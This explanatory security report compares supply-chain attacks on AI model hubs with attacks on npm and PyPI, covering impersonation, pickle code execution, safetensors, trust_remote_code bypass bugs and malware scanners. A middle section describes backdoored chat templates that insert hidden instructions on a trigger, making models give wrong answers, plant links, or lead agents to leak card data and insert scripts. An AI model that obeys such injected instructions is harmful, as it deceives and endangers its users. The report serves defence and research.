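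These were demonstrations, and Unit 42 did not report an attacker doing the same. Google now checks daily for models without an owner and prevents their deployment. Users elsewhere can protect themselves by specifying a model's exact version, which Hugging Face identifies with a long code, or by keeping their own checked copy. The expired email domains that Zahan and colleagues found expose package users to a similar attack, but it requires a password reset as well, whereas an attacker on a hub only has to register the name.

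### Hub pages as lures and storage

Some attackers use Hugging Face without publishing anything that looks like a model. On December 1, 2026, JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces advertising fake cheats for computer games, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). Hugging Face users normally demonstrate AI applications on Spaces, but a Space can also show an ordinary web page. These Spaces sent visitors to GitHub and other sites, where nothing harmful happened until the visitor ran an installer or pasted in a command. The one program JFrog recovered stole browser passwords and gaming sessions.

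The Spaces belonged to 175 accounts, most of them created in 2025, and JFrog thinks the attackers had hijacked some of them. There is no count of victims.

Other attackers use the hub as free storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package that fetched further malware from Hugging Face and saved stolen data in private datasets there. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that an attack on Vietnamese financial organisations also downloaded its payload from a Hugging Face dataset.

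These cases are weak evidence about poisoned models, because the victims were not trying to load one. But if the 3,501 Spaces were included in a total of "malicious uploads to Hugging Face", they would far outnumber the uploads from every model campaign that year.

### Why downloads are not victims

Download counts are the most common measure of these campaigns, but they can be very misleading. Düzgün (2026) scanned more than three million repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads, but described those downloads as victims in the title, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

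A malicious model's download count differs from its number of victims for several reasons. A download does no harm until somebody loads the model, and malicious Python files normally also need trust_remote_code to be enabled before they run. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts. Security researchers and mirrors download malicious models too, and MalHug used a mirrored copy of most of the hub.

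Attackers can also generate downloads themselves. The fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a count that HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" it, 657 had automatically generated names that followed one of two patterns. A high download count makes a repository look trustworthy and may push it up the trending list.

About $5,000 in the main wallet and nine machines seen mining suggest that the attack using fake Qwen2 models worked on somebody. The number of infected servers can't be worked out from these figures, because machines mine at different speeds and the attacker may have had other wallets. The true number could be far below 28,412.

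Download counts can also understate the number of affected machines, since a company may download a model once and install it on hundreds of them. For most campaigns, though, the count is probably best treated as a rough upper limit.

### How the attack routes compare

| Route | Package registries | Model hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted name | 61% of Ohm and colleagues' 174 packages | About 164 suspicious lookalikes among a million models; most of the 2026 campaigns |
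| Claiming an abandoned identity | 2,818 npm maintainers with email addresses on expired domains | Demonstrated by Unit 42 on two cloud platforms |
| Account takeover | Second most common route among Duan and colleagues' 651 packages | Some of the 175 accounts behind the fake game cheats, according to JFrog |
| Worm | 796 packages in the second Shai-Hulud wave | No case in the reports above |
| Lure pages and file storage | Not counted in the package studies | 3,501 Spaces in one campaign |

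Recent campaigns support the prediction that most malicious uploads imitate trusted names. The attackers borrowed the names of Qwen2, Llama, Mistral and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but rarely misspelled them. A name like "qwen2-tiny" is plausible for a legitimate variant, so only the account that published it is suspicious. Checking for misspelled names, as many package tools do, would miss most of these cases.

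Nobody has calculated what share of malicious models are imitations, so it cannot be compared with the 61% for packages. The older uploads in particular fit the imitation pattern less well. Names such as "baller10" do not imitate anything, perhaps because many of those uploads were experiments not meant to attract victims.

Most of the campaigns also fit the prediction that code runs at the first automatic opportunity. The fake Qwen2 models ran their code before any weights were loaded, and the ARTEX agent tried three automatic routes at once. The nullifAI models described in heise online's *Hugging Face* opened reverse shells on infected systems. MalHug's 91 models are weaker evidence because the scanner searched only for code that could run when someone loaded or used a model.

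Hubs differ from npm before July 2026 in that a repository's Python files normally need the user's permission to run. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws that bypassed this safeguard in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, and let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

More often, attackers rely on users to grant permission to run code, or avoid needing it. The fake Qwen2 campaign aimed at people likely to have enabled trust_remote_code. The fake Privacy Filter told its users to run a file by hand, which no change to a loading library can prevent. Attackers may also have moved from pickle files to Python files between 2024 and late 2026, as loading software began to block unsafe pickles. This shift would match the move from install scripts to import-time code on npm, though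 a few campaigns are not enough to establish a trend.

### Why have no takeovers or worms appeared?

The third prediction, that compromised trusted publishers are rarer but reach far more people, is still largely untested. The attackers behind the fake game cheats used hijacked accounts to host new pages, not to poison established models, so that case does not settle it. Intruders who broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026 reached internal databases and service credentials, but there was no sign that they had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

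The way models depend on each other explains the lack of worms fairly convincingly. Installing an npm package automatically installs many others, but loading a model usually loads only that model. Someone who retrains a model normally publishes a new copy of the weights, which does not change if an attacker later alters the original.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, though not necessarily malicious. Together, these models had 419 retrained derivatives. The npm package eslint-scope alone had 15,356 dependents. The gap is large, even though the derivative count is probably too low because it relies on labels that publishers add themselves.

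A worm also needs a publishing token on the machine it infects, and a server that only runs models doesn't need one. This barrier is weaker because people who retrain and share models do keep such tokens, and the malware in the MemTensor packages was written to steal Hugging Face logins. It is unknown how many of the machines that load strangers' models also hold a publishing token.

Neither explanation does much to rule out an ordinary account takeover. The attacker needs only one publisher's token, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Lasso of more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens, which put users of Meta's Llama models at risk. The lack of dependencies between models doesn't protect users either, because software often refers to models directly. The flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study appeared in more than 5,000 code repositories. Unless a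 program specifies a version, it generally gets the latest one uploaded from the publisher's account.

So chance and thin reporting are the more likely explanations for the lack of reported takeovers. If one campaign in ten began with the takeover of a known publisher, there would still be a 43% chance of seeing none among eight unrelated campaigns, roughly the number of malicious-model campaigns described here. Discovery is also haphazard. The attacker's own mistake led Pluto Security to the first wave of fake Qwen2 models, and a takeover that changed only the weights would leave no code to find.

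If a takeover does happen, it could reach many users even if the account's owner isn't famous. One of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced is a small sentiment classifier on an individual's account. It has over 655,000 downloads, is referenced in 449 code repositories and is used in 82 Spaces. An attacker who controlled that account could reach its existing users without having to fake popularity.

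## Do safe file formats stop malicious models?

Safe file formats are very effective against malicious code in a model's weights file. A safetensors file cannot run code, whereas 76 of the 91 malicious models that MalHug found used pickle or a related format to do so. But a safe weights format does not stop attacks through the repository's Python files, configuration or chat template. In 2026 attackers used Python files and chat templates, and researchers showed that a configuration file could be enough.

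### Why loading a pickle can run code

When someone loads a pickle file, Python's unpickler carries out the file's instructions for rebuilding an object, in order. Most of the instructions are simple, such as adding a number or text to a temporary stack of values, or gathering the top few values into a list. But one instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the stack. Pickle has these two instructions because Python objects vary so widely that often the only way to rebuild one is to call the code that creates it.

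The ordinary unpickler does not check which function the file names. A harmless model file calls functions that build tensors, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights, but a malicious one can call a function that runs system commands. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions of a harmless model file beside those of a malicious version. The malicious version starts with a few extra instructions that would delete every file on the user's machine. The original model comes after them, so a less destructive attack could let the model load normally, with no sign of a problem.

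Many model files are pickle files with a different extension. PyTorch's standard save function produces a pickle, usually ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote-control malware when a user loaded them.

### How safetensors keeps code out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. The loader reads a file in three steps:

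1. It reads the first eight bytes, which hold a single number, the length of the header.
2. It reads the header, a block of structured text that lists every tensor with its name, number type, shape and the range of bytes it occupies.
3. It copies the numbers for each tensor from the declared range.

None of these steps looks up or calls a function. An attacker can put any bytes in the third part, but the loader treats them only as numbers.

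The loader also checks that the declared ranges fit the file. If the header lists only one tensor, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of 16-bit numbers, exactly 2,000,000 bytes must follow the header. Düzgün points out that the loader refuses a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot add a program at the end.

An attacker can still hide data in a model's weights. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that showed how to write malware into the lowest bits of the weights, where small changes hardly affect the model. The loader would never run that malware, so some other program would have to extract and start it.

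### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

PyTorch can also load a pickle safely by limiting what its instructions may do. Its weights-only mode uses a restricted unpickler that permits only a short list of functions and types, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors and simple containers. If a file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error before the call takes place. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, and it blocks the ARTEX agent's pickle files.

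The protection depends on the user's software, however. A malicious file that is harmless under PyTorch's current default is dangerous on an older version, or if the user turns weights-only mode off. Users may turn it off to load legitimate older models that contain objects the mode doesn't allow. Software that reads pickles without using PyTorch doesn't get the protection.

Safetensors has no setting that makes its loader run code stored in a model file. But it protects only people who require it, because if a program also accepts pickle files, an attacker can upload one instead.

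### How many models use safetensors?

Use of safetensors is growing, but the available studies do not show what share of Hugging Face's models now use it. A 2025 study by Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still updated in 2024. More of their developers were adopting safetensors, and many of the changes came from a Hugging Face tool that converts PyTorch files automatically. Anyone can ask the tool to convert a public repository's files, and it sends the result to the owner as a proposed change. The researchers collected 43,596 of these proposals and found that most developers ignored them.

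This sample shows how owners of older, actively maintained models reacted to the new format. It is a poor guide to the whole hub, which had almost a million model repositories when the researchers drew the sample in August 2024. Siddiq and colleagues described adoption of safer formats as low in January 2026 but gave no percentage, and their code scans covered only repositories with custom code.

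GGUF matters more for people who run models on their own computers. Large developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers then make quantized versions, which store each number less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary machine. About 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face are in GGUF, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. GGUF doesn't use pickle either, so most of these users already have a format that should not run code from the weights. They also usually get their files from someone other than the model's developer.

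### Models that need their own code

A safe weights file does not help if the model comes with Python code that the user has to run. As noted earlier, Siddiq and colleagues found that 1.7% to 4.7% of repositories on the three large hubs, depending on the hub, relied on custom code. Every repository on the other two hubs in their study, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on it, but these hubs had only 16 and 26 of the roughly 46,000 repositories across all five.

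The share of users who have to decide whether to run such code is probably higher than the share of repositories that contain it, because the models that need custom code are new designs, which attract a lot of attention. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. The researchers attribute the peak to those releases, though they did not test this directly.

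When Hugging Face's software finds custom code, it stops and displays instructions to inspect the code and then set trust_remote_code to true. The setting can only be on or off, and none of the five hubs isolates this code from the rest of the machine. The fake Qwen2 models needed only this permission.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the setting. Some developers thought it only allowed the software to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. Some refused to use it and copied the repository and edited the code themselves. The researchers did not estimate how common each view was, but the setting protects developers less when they misunderstand what it permits.

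### Bugs that bypass the permission

In June and July 2026, security researchers disclosed several bugs that let a model repository run code even if the user had refused permission. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes the most serious one, which SiliconANGLE reported on June 4 in *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

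A model with a standard design, safetensors weights and no Python files could still make the transformers library run malicious code. The library has an optional feature that downloads faster versions of some calculations as Python packages from Hugging Face, and an internal setting determines which package to use. The library copied every setting from a model's configuration file without checking whether the file was allowed to change it. An attacker could therefore name a malicious package in the file, and the library would download and run it while loading the model.

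The bug affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of transformers, but only on machines that also had an add-on called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions between August 2025 and March 2026. Kernels had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, which is probably closer to the number of exposed installations. Even that estimate is uncertain, because one machine can download kernels many times and ready-made server images may already include it.

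Hugging Face fixed the bug on March 4, three months before the public disclosure. Nearly three months after the fix, the affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Users had little reason to update quickly, because Hugging Face had mentioned the change only briefly in its release notes.

A second bug affected LightGlue, a model design in version 5.2.0 of transformers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the model's configuration could override the user's trust_remote_code setting. An attacker could, in effect, grant the permission on the user's behalf.

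Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the July bugs in diffusers arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. The library first downloaded the configuration and checked whether it specified custom code. It then downloaded the other files and determined again what to run, using slightly different rules. A repository could therefore pass the check and still have its code run.

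One variant required the attacker to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two downloads. For a model with 100,000 first-time downloads a day, evenly spread, an attacker would need about three such changes to catch one person. The attacker would also need control of a popular repository, and anyone with that control has simpler options. But this method is hard to notice because the malicious version is online only for an instant.

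Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed the problem by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in transformers. After a user allows a repository's code to run, the library can fetch a newer version of that code than the one it first looked up. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Users can prevent this by specifying an exact version.

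Some programs have also failed to restrict what the code in a chat template can do. Cyber Security News reports that SGLang, a program for serving models, had this flaw in one of its functions, so a GGUF file could run code on the server. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes a flaw with the same cause in llama-cpp-python, whose developers fixed it in 2024.

These bugs show that refusing to run custom code has not always worked, but they do not show that attackers exploited them. For comparison, Pluto Security cites one real attack, the fake Privacy Filter, whose victims had to run a file by hand. For now, persuading users to run a file seems easier than finding flaws in the loading software.

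### Instructions hidden in chat templates

Even with those flaws fixed, an attacker can use a chat template to add instructions to the text the model reads. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu measured the effect in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* by changing only the template in each GGUF file, not the weights.

Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, let τ be a trigger phrase, and let π be the attacker's instruction. With ⊕ again meaning "followed by", the altered template T′ works like this:

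T′(m) = π ⊕ T(m) if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

When the input contains the trigger phrase, the malicious template puts the instruction at the start of the text as a system message. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template, so ordinary testing won't reveal the instruction unless a tester happens to use the phrase.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger. The trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, under normal conditions, but answered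 "a doctor" once the instruction was active.

Other tests measured whether the model would add an attacker's link to its answer and whether an AI agent would carry out an attacker's action while working on another task. The agent figures below come from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| Result measured | Instruction inactive | Instruction active |
|---|---|---|
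| Correct factual answers | 90% | 15% |
| Answers with a visible attacker's link | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with a link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with a link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent tasks in which the attacker's action took place | At most 0.8% | 19% to 69%, depending on the model |

The attack also worked with four programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The researchers tested only three of the 18 models on all four, but success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. Small differences are to be expected, because each program applies the template and passes the same text to the model.

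Existing defences against hidden instructions did little. They mostly mark or separate text that an agent reads from outside sources, such as emails and web pages, but the template's instruction is already in the system message. On a second set of agent tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate for a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

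Two demonstrations used real agent software. In one, a browsing agent sent a user's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached a mock shop's checkout page. Its trigger was wording that appears on any checkout form, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In the other, a coding agent added a malicious script to a web application in all five trials in which the developer used a particular phrase.

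The percentages apply only after the trigger has appeared, so an attack's success in practice would also depend on how often users write the chosen phrase. The lowest agent result was 19%, for Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space, so the low result does not show that the model recognised the attack. The researchers found that models which follow instructions more closely tend to be easier to attack, but they did not show that one causes the other.

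A template is much easier to inspect than weights because it is short, readable text. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. One person spending ten minutes on each template could read them all in about 13 working weeks. Deciding which changes are legitimate would be harder, since companies often add their own instructions or safety rules. A tool that flagged every difference from the original would raise many false alarms.

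Anyone checking a template should look inside the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the file contains a malicious one.

### The scan of November 26, 2026

Until late 2026, the evidence on poisoned templates came mainly from laboratory tests. On November 26, Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The five malicious models mentioned earlier were GGUF files from two accounts, and by November 27 they had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

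The account Mir2k had two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads. On November 22 it created 14 repositories, 12 of which were empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two contained "uncensored" models, which answer requests that the original models would refuse. People who want such a model usually have to rely on unofficial uploads, so an unfamiliar account name would not necessarily deter them.

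Each of Mir2k's two files had a Windows program after the weights. The header of a GGUF file lists where each tensor is, and the software that loads the file ignores anything after the last tensor. The hidden program therefore had no effect on the model and could not start by itself. At this stage the chat templates were clean.

Four days later, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run. Pasting the command into Windows would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

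Splitting the attack made each half look less suspicious. Someone who inspected the model before November 26 would have found a normal template and some unused data. The later change was only a few lines of text. People who had downloaded the model earlier already had the program on their computers, but they were not in immediate danger because their copies still had the clean template.

This makes the download count an especially poor measure of victims. The malicious templates had been online for less than two days when Düzgün recorded the count. If the download rate was steady from November 22, only about 400 to 650 of the 1,946 downloads would have included the malicious template, and those users would still have had to paste the command.

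The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads. When the words "What is" appeared, as they must in a large share of conversations, the model's template inserted a false system message with instructions to download and run a script. This could work only if the model was controlling an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script's final payload, so its purpose is unknown.

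The safetensors loader would have rejected Mir2k's files because of the extra data at the end. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, in a separate file, so timdedid's attack would still have worked. In software that allows it, such as llama.cpp, users can avoid both attacks by supplying a template they have checked instead of using the one in the download.

The scan found five malicious models among 572,184 templates, or about one in 114,000. That suggests attackers rarely use this method, but the true number is probably higher. The scan covered only models that were still online, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that attackers can disguise a template to get past automatic checks.

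### How npm 12 compares

npm 12 made a similar change to package installation in July 2026. Besides blocking install scripts by default, it refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows them, as GitHub explains. On both services, attackers have lost the easiest way to run code automatically. They can still seek permission, look for bugs, or find another way to get their code or instructions used.

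Both restrictions are practical because few uploads need an exception. Zahan and colleagues found that 2.2% of npm packages had an install script in 2021, close to the 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But some of the exceptions are very popular. One example in JFrog's *npm v12's Biggest Security Change* is esbuild, which has 206 million downloads a week and has used an install script. Many developers will therefore approve at least one script, in the same way that many people turned on trust_remote_code to run DeepSeek-R1.

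An approval can also cover code that the user never checked. JFrog warns that approving an npm package by name alone also approves its future versions. An attacker who takes over the package can then add a malicious script, and npm will run it without new approval. A model repository's Python files carry the same risk if the user allows them without specifying a version. In both cases, it is safer to approve one exact version and check the code again before updating.

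npm has had its own bugs of this type. In February 2026, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) disclosed that a Git dependency could include a settings file that made npm run an attacker's program, even if the user had turned install scripts off. The bug in transformers also let a settings file cause code to run after the user had refused permission. By blocking Git dependencies unless the user allows them, npm 12 closes this route for most projects.

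JFrog's figures suggest that the new defaults in npm 12 will stop only about half of current attacks. Of the malicious npm packages JFrog observed over the past year, 46% used install scripts, 3.5% Git dependencies and 3.5% outside web addresses. The other 47% used methods that npm 12 does not block, such as code that runs when a program imports the package. JFrog made this estimate before the release, so it does not show how attackers responded. One package from April 2026 already contained both an install script and code that ran on import, so it would have worked under the old or new defaults.

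The biggest difference between package registries and model hubs is that packages consist of code that developers intend to run, while most models don't need any code of their own. An attacker who can't use install scripts can still wait until a program uses the package. But if a model's weights are in safetensors, the user refuses custom code and the loading software works correctly, an attacker has to get a person or an agent to run the malicious program. Safe defaults should therefore reduce malicious code more on model hubs than on npm, although they have no effect on behavioural backdoors, which any format can carry.

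## How well do scanners find malicious packages and malicious models?

In tests, the best scanners find more than 90% of known malicious packages. They do worse on live uploads, because registries can tolerate very few false alarms, and a scanner tuned to avoid them misses many real attacks. Scanners for models have the same weakness. Malicious models also appear to be rarer than malicious packages, so a larger share of alarms are false unless the scanner can first exclude the many models that contain no code.

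### Four kinds of scanner

Malicious and harmless programs use the same functions, which makes them hard to tell apart. A package that contacts a website could be stealing passwords or checking for updates. The main kinds of scanner use different evidence to decide whether a program is malicious.

Rule-based scanners compare a package's code and metadata with hand-written patterns. A loose rule might flag every package that can run system commands. A stricter rule might, as MalHug's tracing did for models, flag only packages that read secrets and then send them out. Rules are fast and easy to explain, but somebody has to write new ones when attackers change their methods.

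Learned scanners use a statistical model trained on examples of malicious and harmless packages. The model weighs features such as the number of network calls or the presence of an install script. It can detect combinations of features that nobody has written a rule for, but it works poorly on malware unlike its training examples.

Behavioural scanners run the package or load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. Disguising code helps attackers less against these scanners, because the code still has to do something harmful eventually. However, the scanners miss harmful code that stays idle during the test.

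The newest kind of scanner uses a language model to assess whether the code's purpose is malicious. The language model can consider what the package is supposed to do, but it is slow and can misread the code.

Researchers usually report a scanner's recall, the share of malicious items it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the scanner flags.

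### A comparison of npm scanners

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 scanners, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. The malicious ones came from research collections and from mirrors that still held packages npm had deleted. Three experts reviewed 7,787 candidates and rejected 1,367 of them, about one in six, as wrongly labelled malware. The harmless packages were among the most downloaded on npm.

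The table gives some of the results. The false positive rates follow from the study's other figures.

| Scanner | Kind | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | Rules | 98.7% | 50.4% | 85.5% |
| Packj, running the package | Behavioural | 95.5% | 56.8% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | Rules | 89.9% | 97.0% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Rules | 46.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
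| SAP, decision tree | Learned | 65.6% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model | 93.8% | 98.2% | 1.5% |

The static version of Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions, so it flags nearly all the malware but also most of the harmless packages. GENIE is far more selective. Its rule for detecting theft of system information requires at least three different pieces of data to go to the same web destination, so it misses simpler thefts.

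The two language-model scanners, IntelGuard and SocketAI, both used GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, asks the model to challenge its initial findings, and this often turned a correct detection into a miss. IntelGuard looks up similar cases in a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of past attacks and gives them to the model for comparison.

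These results probably overstate how well some of the scanners perform. The experts judged each package by the code that GuardDog and another scanner, OSSGadget, had flagged, and at least one of the two flagged all but 68 of the 6,420 malicious packages. Malware that neither tool can detect may therefore be missing from the test. IntelGuard's collection of reports may also describe some of the test packages, since all the packages were publicly known.

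The malware was also mostly easy to recognise, because 80.3% of it did nothing to avoid detection. Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers did not bother because npm did not check packages before publishing them. npm has since started checking them, which gives attackers a reason to hide their malware better.

Learned scanners also become outdated. The SAP decision tree, trained on the 102 distinct packages that Ladisa and colleagues had selected, found 87% of the malware published in 2021 but only 39% of that published in 2023. Malware had become shorter and simpler, which made it more like ordinary code. GuardDog's recall recovered after an earlier decline because its developers updated the rules.

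### Results on live PyPI uploads

A test with nearly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages is a poor guide to how many alarms a registry would have to check. Two studies of PyPI are a better guide.

*MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning scanner on 64,348 packages uploaded between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. The scanner flagged 144 packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 of them (78%) were malicious. The other 31 were false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. Of these, 25 were test or demonstration packages and six were pranks, such as "crazy-thursday", which displayed messages on the user's screen. Nobody checked the 64,204 packages that the scanner did not flag, so its recall on these uploads is unknown.

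In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) scanned 91,949 PyPI releases over 37 days in spring 2025. They counted 216 malicious releases by combining public malware databases with their own checks of flagged packages. Their machine-learning scanner gives each release a score, and its operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The table gives the results for four limits on the false positive rate.

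| Limit on false positive rate | Malicious releases found, out of 216 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

The researchers chose the 0.1% limit for PyPI because its maintainers have little time. In an earlier study, the maintainers estimated that they had about 20 minutes a week. With this setting, the scanner found 2.48 malicious releases and raised about two false alarms a day, but missed 57% of the known malware. Those false alarms would take up around 15 of the 20 minutes. PyPI began a trial of its own malware scanning in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false positives.

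A company can accept a much looser limit on false alarms because it uses far fewer packages. Montaruli and colleagues also scanned 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company depended on. Set for the 10% limit, the scanner raised only 46 false alarms in 37 days. None of the packages came under attack in that time, so the trial couldn't measure how many attacks the company would have caught.

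The same study tested scanners on known malicious packages, disguised by rewriting their code without changing what it did. In the laboratory, the disguises cut the best scanner's recall from 95% to 24% at a 1% false positive rate. Training the scanner on disguised examples raised recall to 87%. But the extra training made little difference on an earlier set of live uploads, where the scanner made 246 detections instead of 242. Most attackers on PyPI were not yet using these disguises.

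GuardDog's results show that a scanner's performance in one setting may not carry over to another. It found 90% of the npm malware in Guo and colleagues' test at a false positive rate of about 2.5%, but only 6.6% of the PyPI malware in Montaruli and colleagues' laboratory test at a false positive rate of 1%. The stricter false positive limit explains some of the gap, and GuardDog's rules may also contribute. Two of them, including one about npm install scripts, produced over 90% of its detections on npm.

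Language models may eventually offer both high recall and few false alarms. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) divided the analysis among several AI agents, which could decode hidden text and look up web addresses. The system found 98.4% of 500 malicious PyPI packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,500 harmless ones (0.08%), though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. CHASE also reads only the installation file, the file that runs on import, and whatever that second file imports. It takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package, so keeping up with the roughly 2,500 releases a day in Montaruli and colleagues' sample would require at least eight servers like the one in the study.

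### Why rare malware leads to mostly false alarms

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are malicious, as well as on the scanner. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

When malware is rare, about half of a scanner's alarms are real if its false positive rate equals the prevalence of malware times the share of malware it detects. A scanner that detects all malware therefore needs a false positive rate about as low as the prevalence for half its alarms to be real.

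npm shows how much this matters in practice. GitHub reported in April 2026 that developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day there, hundreds of them malicious. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 are malicious. IntelGuard, at the rates in Guo and colleagues' test, would find about 281 of them and raise about 440 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 98% to 39% with no change in the scanner. The real result might be somewhat better, because popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones.

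Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms. In the same test, the packages flagged by both GuardDog and IntelGuard included 86.3% of the malware, with a precision of 99.5% and a false positive rate of about 0.4%. Among the day's 30,000 packages, the pair would find 259 malicious ones and raise about 118 false alarms, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms would be real.

Sejfia and Schäfer (2022), in *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*, reduced false alarms by trying to rebuild each flagged package from its public source code. Their system dropped the alarm if the result matched the package, since attackers rarely publish their malicious source. In a week with 96,287 new npm package versions, the system found 95 previously unknown malicious ones. After retraining, it wrongly flagged fewer than one package in a thousand.

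The next table assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% and perfect recall for both models and packages. The 105,000 recent models are Hugging Face uploads from March 25 to May 5, 2026, which Ali and Case (2026) scanned for *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

| Items scanned | Malicious items found | Prevalence | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
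| 3,273,389 models online in November 2026 (Düzgün) | 5 | 1 in 655,000 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| 705,991 models online in 2024 (MalHug) | 91 | 1 in 7,800 | 706 | 11% |
| 105,000 new models in spring 2026 (Ali and Case) | 41 | 1 in 2,600 | 105 | 28% |
| 91,949 new PyPI releases in spring 2025 (Montaruli and colleagues) | 216 | 1 in 430 | 92 | 70% |

The top two rows aren't directly comparable with the bottom one, because they count models online at one time, after the hub had removed some of the malicious ones, while the PyPI row counts new uploads. Düzgün's five are also a partial count, since that scan looked for poisoned chat templates and not for malicious pickles or Python files. The 0.15% illustrates the arithmetic but is a poor estimate of what a hub's reviewers would face.

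Ali and Case's figure is the best match for PyPI's because both cover new uploads. Comparing the two suggests that a new PyPI release was about six times as likely to be malicious as a new model. Even this comparison is rough, because the samples are a year apart and Ali and Case single out only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. One of those two appears to be the fake Qwen2 model from March 2026.

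### npm's scan before publication

Until July 2026, npm let people install packages while it scanned them for malware. When the scanner flagged something, a person checked it before npm acted. GitHub explained that even a 1% false positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

On July 28, GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* a scan of new package versions before they become available. The scan typically takes about five minutes, and 15 or more at busy times. npm then publishes the version, holds it for human review, or blocks it. The publisher of a blocked package may be able to appeal.

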